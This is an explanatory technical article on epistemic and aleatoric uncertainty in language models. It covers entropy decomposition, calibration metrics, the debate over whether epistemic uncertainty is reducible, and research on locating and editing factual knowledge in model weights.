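# Epistemic uncertainty in language models: parameters, undisclosed training data and unfamiliar inputs

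## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain because it lacks knowledge?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows everything relevant to the problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Nobody can work out in advance whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out by looking it up in a dictionary.

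A language model's answers can vary because the request allows many good responses or because the model lacks knowledge. If someone asks for a short story, no further fact would single out one right response. A question about somebody's birthday has one right answer, and a model that gives a different date each time lacks that information. The output varies in both cases, but the remedies differ. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with a search or with handing the question to someone else.

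### One trained model, one distribution

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a list of probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. A model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

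The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a user who asks the same question ten times gets ten draws from the same distribution.

That distribution does not show why it is spread out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that a standard neural network yields probabilities but no information about how much confidence to place in them. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, having seen many such days, or can estimate it at 20% from hardly any data. A listener cannot tell from the percentage alone which kind of forecast it is.

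*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about a little-known person. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

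The date is not random in the everyday sense, because it has been in official records for decades. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an account of the same research for general readers, calls birthdays "essentially random", which is also right in a sense. An algorithm trained on millions of pet photos can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however good it is, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Whether a birthday is random therefore depends on whether the information available is a photo or a register that records the date. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty changes with the problem setting, so researchers dispute what "reducible" should mean.

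### Splitting the entropy in two

Telling the two kinds apart takes a measure of spread and more than one version of the model. The usual measure is entropy. For each possible answer y, multiply its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits here. A distribution with all the probability on one answer has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two answers has 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.469. If all 365 dates of an ordinary year are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 365, or about 8.51 bits.

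The versions of the model come from the posterior, a probability distribution over parameter values that takes the training data into account. It is built from a prior, which expresses how plausible each setting of the parameters was before any data came in. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each setting assigns to the training data, and rescaling so that everything sums to 1, gives the posterior. Settings that fit the data well become more probable, and the others become less so. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) explains that most text-generating models instead learn by maximum likelihood estimation, a search for the one setting that makes the training data most probable. This method does not record how many other settings would have done about as well.

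With a posterior in hand, one can average the predictions of all the settings, each according to its weight. The entropy of this averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy under each setting + mutual information between answer and parameters

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. Fixing the parameters at one setting removes all doubt about them, so any spread left in the answers counts as uncertainty in the question itself. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much learning the right answer would reduce the entropy of the parameters on average, and it is large when plausible settings give different predictions.

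Suppose that the posterior leaves only two settings, equally plausible, and that a question has two possible answers, A and B. Setting 1 and setting 2 may disagree about A, or they may both be undecided:

| | Setting 1: probability of A | Setting 2: probability of A | Averaged probability of A | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
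| Both undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The 0.531 bits are the amount by which learning the right answer reduces uncertainty about the parameters. Before the answer is known, the two settings are equally plausible, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the answer is A, setting 1 becomes nine times as plausible as setting 2, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. If it is B, setting 2 becomes the more plausible by the same ratio, and the uncertainty falls equally. When both settings give A and B equal probability, the answer favours neither setting, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. The averaged output is 0.5 in both rows of the table, so a person who sees only that number cannot tell which row applies.

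This calculation is hard to apply to a real language model. A company normally deploys a single set of parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that treating this one set as the whole posterior makes the mutual information zero, so all the remaining uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, including any that reflects missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates would then count as pure chance. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the mutual information also has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Researchers therefore use substitutes, mainly ensembles, which are several models that they train or sample separately and then compare.

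The formula also has a subtler problem, which unlimited computing power would not fix. If 365 equally plausible parameter settings each put all their probability on a different date for Kalai's birthday, the total uncertainty is 8.51 bits, all of it epistemic. If every setting instead spreads its probability evenly over the year, the total is still 8.51 bits, but the settings agree, so the formula counts all of it as aleatoric, even though the birthday is a recorded fact. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the general objection that the average entropy includes any ignorance that all the models share.

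They also define epistemic uncertainty another way. For a calibrated model, meaning one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, it is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction fails to capture. Because a person's name determines their birthday, the model that spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates has 8.51 bits of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. The first formula gives the reverse for the same output. The second definition is closer to what people mean by missing knowledge, but it requires an estimate of how predictable the text really is, which disagreement between models does not supply. Most published "epistemic" scores are based on that disagreement. A low score shows that the models agree, but they may agree because they all lack the same fact.

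### Judging a confidence score

A confidence score is useful only if it is related to whether the answer is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish confidence, which applies to one answer, such as "15 June", from uncertainty, which describes the whole spread of possible answers. They also distinguish two ways a confidence score can be good.

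Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are correct. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. For example, if 60 answers have 90% confidence and 45 are right, the gap is 15 points. If another 40 have 60% confidence and 24 are right, the gap is zero. The error over all 100 answers is then 9 points. The result depends partly on how the analyst draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

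The other is ranking. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for instance a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Acting on a score requires a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases above it. AUC summarizes the trade-off between these rates over all thresholds, so a score with a respectable AUC can still give poor results at the threshold chosen.

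Good calibration does not imply good ranking. A model that gives every date of the year a probability of 1/365 is right about once in 365 times, so its calibration is excellent, but its answers are useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token. It is also fully calibrated. Calibration measures how well probabilities match observed frequencies, but it doesn't measure how much information went into those probabilities.

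Measuring a language model's uncertainty also requires deciding what counts as one answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so a model's probability can be split between them even when the answer is not in doubt. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports calibration over meanings, using four question-answering datasets and models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only the initial training on next-token prediction, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. Later training to follow instructions could damage this calibration, as could step-by-step reasoning, which left base models underconfident. A base model's probabilities can therefore be given some trust as estimates of how often its answers are correct, but the same can't be assumed for the chatbots that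 people actually use.

### Where the missing knowledge comes from

Baan and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty on the side of the model: model specification, parameter estimation and distribution shift.

Model specification covers the choices that determine what a model can learn, such as its architecture and number of parameters. A small model may lack the capacity to store the birthdays of minor researchers, whatever text it trains on. Other models of the same design share this limit, which is one possible cause of the shared ignorance in the example of the evenly spread dates.

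Parameter estimation concerns which parameter values are right once the model's design is fixed. If Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, values that produce 3 July and values that produce 15 June fit the text equally well, and accidents such as the starting values and the order of the data determine which ones training reaches. Uncertainty about which values are right is parameter uncertainty in the strict sense, and the mutual information in the entropy formula is meant to capture it.

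Distribution shift is a difference between training and use. The inputs can differ. For example, the training text may have included Kalai's birthday on an English web page, but a user asks for it in Swahili, or pastes in a badly scanned form and asks whether the date on it is correct. The right answer is the same, but the question is unlike anything the model was trained on. The correct answer to a question can also change. If Kalai changed employers after training ended, the model would give an out-of-date answer to a familiar question about where he works.

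Many accounts use "aleatoric" to mean both "due to the data" and "irreducible", and "epistemic" to mean both "due to the model" and "reducible". Baan and colleagues object that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate matters. For example, variation between human writers is a property of the data, but clearer instructions to the people who write the training examples will reduce it. They also argue that nobody can reduce uncertainty about parameters, which belongs to the model, without first representing it. The first example is convincing, but the second goes too far, because more text about Kalai would narrow down the parameters even if nobody had written out a posterior. The distinction is still useful, because knowing where an uncertainty comes from is not enough to determine whether anyone can reduce it, or who can.

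Undisclosed training data is not on Baan and colleagues' list, and it differs in kind from the items that are. They treat uncertainty as the state of an agent with limited knowledge of the world. In an ordinary chat, that agent could be the model or the person using it, and undisclosed training data primarily makes the user uncertain about the model. Someone who receives the answer "15 June" may wonder whether any page with Kalai's birthday was in the training text. That question has a definite answer, which the developer may be able to look up. The user usually cannot, and can at best guess from the model's behaviour using indirect methods known as membership inference.

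The model's lack of knowledge and the user's lack of knowledge about its training data can be reduced separately. If the developer published the full training text, the user could search it, find no birthday and stop trusting the answer, but the parameters would be unchanged and the model would go on producing the same assortment of dates. If the developer instead trained the model further on the right date and told nobody, the answer would improve, but the user would know no more about the training data than before. The training text still does much to determine the parameters, so a user who could inspect it could better judge when the model is likely to be wrong. Without it, the user has only the output to go on. Liu and colleagues list as an open problem that users struggle to tell whether an inconsistent answer comes from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or the random sampling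 of tokens.

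## Is epistemic uncertainty always reducible?

Epistemic uncertainty is always reducible by the most common definition in machine learning. According to Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, the field's most-cited wording comes from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, who wrote of uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, likewise states that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulates. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same idea to language models, where the extra data can also be worked examples in the prompt.

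Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the reasoning behind the definition by comparing three predictors: the best possible one given the inputs, the best one that the chosen type of model can express, and the one that training actually produces. Even the best possible predictor makes errors when the same input can lead to different outcomes, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. The gaps between the three predictors are epistemic uncertainty. More data brings the trained predictor closer to the best of its type, and with unlimited data a sound learning method reaches it. The gap between the best of its type and the best possible predictor depends on the model's flexibility. Deep neural networks are so flexible that Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat this gap as practically zero, so enough data should remove all of such a network's epistemic uncertainty.

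The argument holds only while the problem stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of estimating a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly. Each toss narrows the estimate, but if somebody may swap the coin at any moment, the earlier tosses are little help in predicting the next one.

### The split depends on how one models the problem

Engineers discussed this question before machine learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, and quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

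Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends partly on the available inputs, as with the pets' birthdays, which a register contains but a photo does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap along one axis but separate when a second axis is added. They note that adding the axis lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), physicists face the same choice, since a model that tracks more hidden quantities can reveal structure in what looked like noise.

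Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the type of model as well as the inputs. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. More data will never make the line fit. Some researchers therefore count the misfit as aleatoric, because they define aleatoric uncertainty as what remains with the best model of a given type. Others count it as epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. A team that labels the misfit "irreducible" may never try the curved model.

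In a conversation, whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric can change from one message to the next. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, when the release date differs by country. Given only the question, nobody could say which date is right, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But a chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. On this view, the uncertainty is epistemic as long as the chatbot is prepared to ask, and aleatoric after that. Ambiguous questions are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that they make up 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries.

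The distinction is still not arbitrary, because once someone has fixed the inputs, the type of model and the source of data, whether more data would reduce the uncertainty is a factual question. Even then, researchers disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty.

### Maximal or almost zero

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for a single input. Training rules out every probability except 0 and 1, leaving two possible models. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, because one model predicts "no" with certainty and the other predicts "yes" with certainty. If the two are equally plausible, the mutual information is 1 bit. But axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 require epistemic uncertainty to fall as the set of remaining models shrinks. The learner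 started with every probability from 0 to 1 and has two left, so by that standard it has almost no epistemic uncertainty.

The two standards also give different results for a learner that has ruled out nothing and finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Counting the surviving models puts its epistemic uncertainty at the maximum, but the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, because most of the surviving models themselves leave the outcome uncertain. A third group of researchers measures how much training data lies near the input, and neither description gives them enough information to do that.

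The disagreement measure is more relevant to a person who needs a yes or a no, because the learner with two models left can only guess. But that learner could identify the right model from a single observed outcome, while the learner that has ruled out nothing would need many. The uncertainty of a prediction and the amount of data needed to resolve it are separate quantities, so a single "epistemic" score cannot represent both.

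Such scores are also in doubt because the entropy formula's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated in tests on images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93. An image that scored high on one kind of uncertainty therefore nearly always scored high on the other. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the same paper but give the range as 0.8 to 0.999.

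Mucsányi and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so their figures may not apply to language models. The figures also don't prove that the two kinds of uncertainty are inseparable. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images, so a model knows less about them. The researchers estimated that this effect produces a correlation of at most 0.45. They also paired two scores that do not come from the formula, and found a correlation of only 0.15. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, and the other was the distance of an image from the training images in the model's internal representation. The distance score was the best at detecting artificially corrupted images and was unrelated to disagreement among human labellers, as an epistemic score should be. However, its advantage disappeared when the corruption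 was stronger than the level used to tune it. The results count against the formula as applied to these classifiers more than against the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty.

### A problem that more of the same data cannot solve

Young goes further and constructs a case in which the standard measure and the standard definition contradict each other. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1. A single fair coin toss sets a hidden bit, J, to 0 or 1. Each label in region 0 is a fresh coin toss, independent of J, while every label in region 1 equals J. All the training data comes from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

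Both values of J make the labels in region 0 equally likely, so even a million of those labels do not change the odds on J. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that different states of the world fit all the available data equally well. The uncertainty about the label in region 1 therefore stays at log 2, which is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Someone who knew J could predict that label with certainty, so the aleatoric part of the formula is zero and the mutual information is log 2. A single label from region 1 reveals J and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

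This uncertainty is entirely epistemic according to the measure, but not according to the definition, because no amount of training data reduces it. If there are only two categories, it would then have to be aleatoric, yet the formula puts the aleatoric part at zero and one observation would remove the uncertainty. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. The uncertainty affects the prediction itself, whereas the redundant parameters that David Rügamer studied in 2026 can vary without changing any output.

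Young's solution is to specify what data a person is allowed to collect. This produces three classes:

| Class | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, as long as the problem stays as posed | The next label in region 0 |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The bias of a coin that one can keep tossing |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The label in region 1 |

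The last class depends on which other sources are available. If a fire had destroyed every record of a person's birthday and nobody remembered it, no source could supply the date. The uncertainty would be irreducible even though the date is not random, and the case fits none of the three classes.

Young also shows that new data can increase the epistemic part. For example, someone might want to predict coin toss B, which is independent of coin toss A. Knowing A would not help, so if A is the only hidden quantity in the formula, the whole bit of uncertainty about B counts as aleatoric. If a sensor then reports whether the two tosses match, B is still as hard to predict, but anyone who learned A could work out B, so the same bit counts as epistemic.

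In a more realistic example, a random smooth curve behaves the same way under two hypotheses within the sampled range, but differently outside it. When Young raised the number of observations within the range from 2 to 32, the epistemic term for a point outside it rose by about a quarter. Young infers that collecting such data is useless at best. This is true for the epistemic term, but the data still help with the prediction. On average, new data cannot raise the total uncertainty, and the "aleatoric" term in this example includes ignorance about the shape of the curve, which the observations reduce. This ignorance counts as aleatoric only because Young's hidden quantity is the choice between the two hypotheses and not the curve itself.

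### When a little useful data gets in

Real training data is rarely as one-sided as this. Young therefore lets a small share η of the samples come from region 1, and adds noise, so that a label there differs from J with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, even someone who knows J faces 0.325 nats of aleatoric uncertainty. That leaves 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty at the start. Young proves that, on average, at least a quarter of it remains after n samples as long as

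n · η · (1 − 2ε)² ≤ ½

With ε = 0.1, the squared term is 0.64. If one sample in a million comes from region 1, the condition holds for n up to 0.5 / (0.64 × 0.000001) = 781,250. For any n up to that limit, at least 0.092 nats remain.

Only labels from region 1 are useful, and the proof depends on their expected number, n · η, which is 0.78 at 781,250 samples. The bound is cautious, because with that much data there is still a 46% chance of having no useful sample, in which case the full 0.368 nats remain. Choosing which region to sample greatly reduces the number of labels needed. By another of Young's bounds, ten labels taken directly from region 1 leave at most 0.006 nats on average, while the same guarantee takes nearly 13 million samples from the mixed source.

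For any η above zero, unlimited data eventually removes the uncertainty, so the standard definition is strictly wrong only when the overlap is exactly zero. With limited data, though, a tiny overlap is hardly different from none. A million samples help little if only one in a hundred million is useful.

### Why good calibration does not reveal it

A model trained only on region 0 can do no better than predict a 50% probability that the label in region 1 is 1. Across many problems of this kind, each with its own toss for J, the label is 1 half the time, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match observed frequencies, would therefore leave it unchanged.

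J has one value within a single problem, so anyone who compared the 50% predictions with labels from region 1 would find the same label every time and see that something was wrong. But the first of those labels would already have revealed J's value, making the check redundant. A tester who has labels only from region 0 sees a model that predicts 50% for fair coin tosses, and finds no fault with it. A paper on scientific discovery, also titled *Position* (2026), makes the similar point that a model can predict well without identifying which of several mechanisms produced the data.

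### Did "reducible" ever mean more of the same?

Few researchers would defend the definition in the form Young attacks. Most would say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle by some data, and a label from region 1 would count. Young anticipates this reply and answers that it abandons the definition as written. Whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one may collect, which is the point of the three classes. If any data is allowed, calling an uncertainty reducible adds nothing to what the mutual information already measures.

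Young adds that practice is less careful than theory. Researchers validate epistemic scores by showing that they fall as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used method has this fall built into its formula. Both practices assume that more data of the same kind is what counts, and Young's example is a fair objection to them. (Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can vanish while the true epistemic uncertainty stays put.)

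Young's third target is active learning, in which a system chooses which inputs to have labeled. The criticism is weaker here. If the candidates include an input from region 1, the mutual-information score is log 2 for that input and zero for any input from region 0, so the system would choose the input whose label reveals J. It would waste queries only if no candidate came from region 1.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still has defenders. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) quotes Sale and colleagues, who attribute its alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Young's theorem is compatible with that view, because it proves that one formula conflicts with one definition and does not refute the distinction between chance and ignorance.

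Young's results all concern small constructions. The only neural networks in the experiments have one hidden layer of 32 units, and none is a language model. Applying the results to language models is an inference, and it is more plausible for facts like Kalai's birthday, which cannot be worked out from other text. If none of the websites that a developer collects gives the date, more pages from the same websites will not help, but one entry in a register would. The overlap bound suggests that the difficulty is greatest for facts whose expected number of appearances in a training set is below one. Much other knowledge is connected. For example, a model trained on a lot of Spanish and Italian has already learned much that applies to Catalan. The comparison fails for such knowledge because the construction requires that region 0 contain no information about region 1.

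### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) would replace the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers use the two terms for half a dozen different quantities, and that defining uncertainty in terms of a decision removes the confusion. Someone has to choose an action without knowing some fact, and a loss function gives how bad each action is for each possible truth. The person's uncertainty is the lowest loss they can expect from any available action, given their beliefs. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, it is the entropy.

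With other losses, the same beliefs give different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose that, in the version without noise, a clerk has to enter the label from region 1 on a form and loses 1 point for a wrong entry. At even odds, the clerk loses 0.5 points on average by guessing, so the uncertainty is 0.5. If the clerk can look up the label for a penalty of 0.1 points, that becomes the best action and the uncertainty drops to 0.1, although the entropy is still 1 bit.

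The reducible part is the amount by which this expected loss would fall with new data. Defining it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. In Young's example, none of the uncertainty is reducible if the policy samples only region 0, but all of it is if the policy includes region 1. This definition avoids the contradiction because it allows the reducible part to differ from the mutual information.

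Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the mutual information as an estimate of how far a model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. They tested it on simple simulated models for which they could calculate the true figure, and found that it could be far off when data was scarce. The calculation relies on the model's predictions of future data, which are poor when the model has little data to learn from. In the same simulations, the mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would narrow down the parameters. They suggest that this may explain why it works well for choosing data in active learning even though it is a poor guide to what is reducible in the long run.

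A score that a model computes from its own beliefs also generally cannot measure how far its predictions are from reality. Starting from a loss in much the same way, Alamri and colleagues derive the familiar aleatoric and epistemic terms and a third, "grounding", for this distance. Unlike the epistemic term, grounding is large when all the plausible settings give the same uninformed predictions, as with the evenly spread birthdays. In general, calculating it requires knowing the true probabilities.

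The decision-based account also requires information that people often lack. Bickford Smith and colleagues concede that the right loss function can be hard to specify. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not know how much a wrong birthday will harm a particular user, and the user cannot choose where the next batch of training data comes from.

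## Can anyone tell which parameters hold which knowledge?

Whatever a language model has learned lies in its parameters, but nobody can look up a fact there as one looks up a date in a register. Researchers can search a model for individual facts, with partial success. Whether they find a fact and whether the model's answer is uncertain are separate matters, and three claims about parameters are easy to confuse:

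| Claim | Example | Is the answer uncertain? |
|---|---|---|
| Observers do not know which weights carry a fact | A model reliably places the Space Needle in Seattle, but nobody can point to the weights responsible | No |
| Many weight settings compute the same function | Two models differ only in the order of their internal units and give identical outputs | No |
| Plausible weight settings give different answers | One setting gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, another gives 15 June | Yes |

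Someone who doesn't know where a model stores a fact is missing information about the model. A complete map of the weights would supply that information without changing any of the model's outputs. The answer itself is uncertain only when plausible parameter settings disagree about it.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each neuron in an MLP responds to some pattern in the hidden state by adding something to that state.

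Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. They give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and run it three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the sentence normally and gives "Seattle" a high probability. The researchers record every hidden state.
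2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one position in one layer they put back the hidden state from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there without interference.

The rise in probability from the corrupted run to the restored run measures how much the restored state contributes. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state had raised the probability to 0.462, it would have recovered half of the loss. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer produces a map of how much each state contributes.

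Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. States in the last layers near the end of the sentence also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there, but the importance of the earlier site was a new finding. The researchers inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

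Later work confirms this pattern in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early site dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention in all four models tested, including models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Moir* (2026) presents an editing method and traces six newer models. Factual recall was most concentrated in the Qwen3 models, began earliest in Llama-3.1 and was most spread out in OLMo2.

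These results are averages over many facts, and the location of a single fact is much less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced reworded versions of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The trace for "Paris" pointed to layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 after "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and a third wording gave layer 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a handful of examples in an old model, but where a fact is stored should not depend on how the sentence is worded, so the trace seems to show the path that one computation took.

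### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix in one MLP as a table that links keys to values. The key represents a subject, and the value represents what the model should recall about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a value that produces the output "Paris" and links it to the key for "Space Needle", changing the other entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary further training of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is not good evidence of where a fact was stored.

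Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if the fact is stored there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

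ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues largely addressed this problem by testing four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It did best in an artificial task that they had designed to resemble tracing.

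They suggest that information builds up in the hidden state from layer to layer, so a strong change at one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. On this view, tracing shows where information passes during a computation, while editing shows where an intervention can change the result, and knowing one location doesn't necessarily tell you the other.

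An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a related token first appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", as intended, that word was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edited model apparently arrived at its answer differently from the original.

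Methods of locating facts are difficult to check because nobody knows the true locations. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one method against locations proposed by another is circular. It proposes a testbed where researchers choose which weights will hold some knowledge before the model trains on it, so that they know the true locations. *LACUNA* also cites a 2025 finding that targeting the parameters picked out by such methods does not cause the success of edits or unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model).

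*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a better result for models that process both images and text. It notes that a tracing result is not automatically "an editing recipe", so it combines tracing with two other tests, one of which transplants weights. The layers chosen this way proved important for removing one person's identity while leaving other knowledge intact. Tracing may therefore be useful alongside other evidence, even though it is a poor guide on its own.

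### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Some researchers have looked for facts in single neurons. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLPs work like a memory in which some neurons detect a pattern and others supply the matching output. The patterns they found were shallow, for instance periods of time that end with the letter "a". According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Damai Dai and colleagues claimed in 2022 that these memories also store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, and introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They identified the neurons with the most influence on an answer, then checked that amplifying or suppressing those neurons made the model express the fact more or less strongly.

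Critics consider this too simple. Their main objection, summarized in *Truth Neurons* (2025), is that linguistic features can be edited in a similar way. If adjusting a few neurons changes a model's grammar as readily as its answers about geography, then a successful edit does not show that those neurons hold facts.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Eight neurons were each among the twenty most influential for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Berlin" to "Jupiter". If these neurons stored particular facts, they should have differed from one fact to the next. Switching off the top twenty neurons also raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it. Balogh concludes that these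 neurons amplify or suppress information that attention has already supplied, rather than containing the answer themselves.

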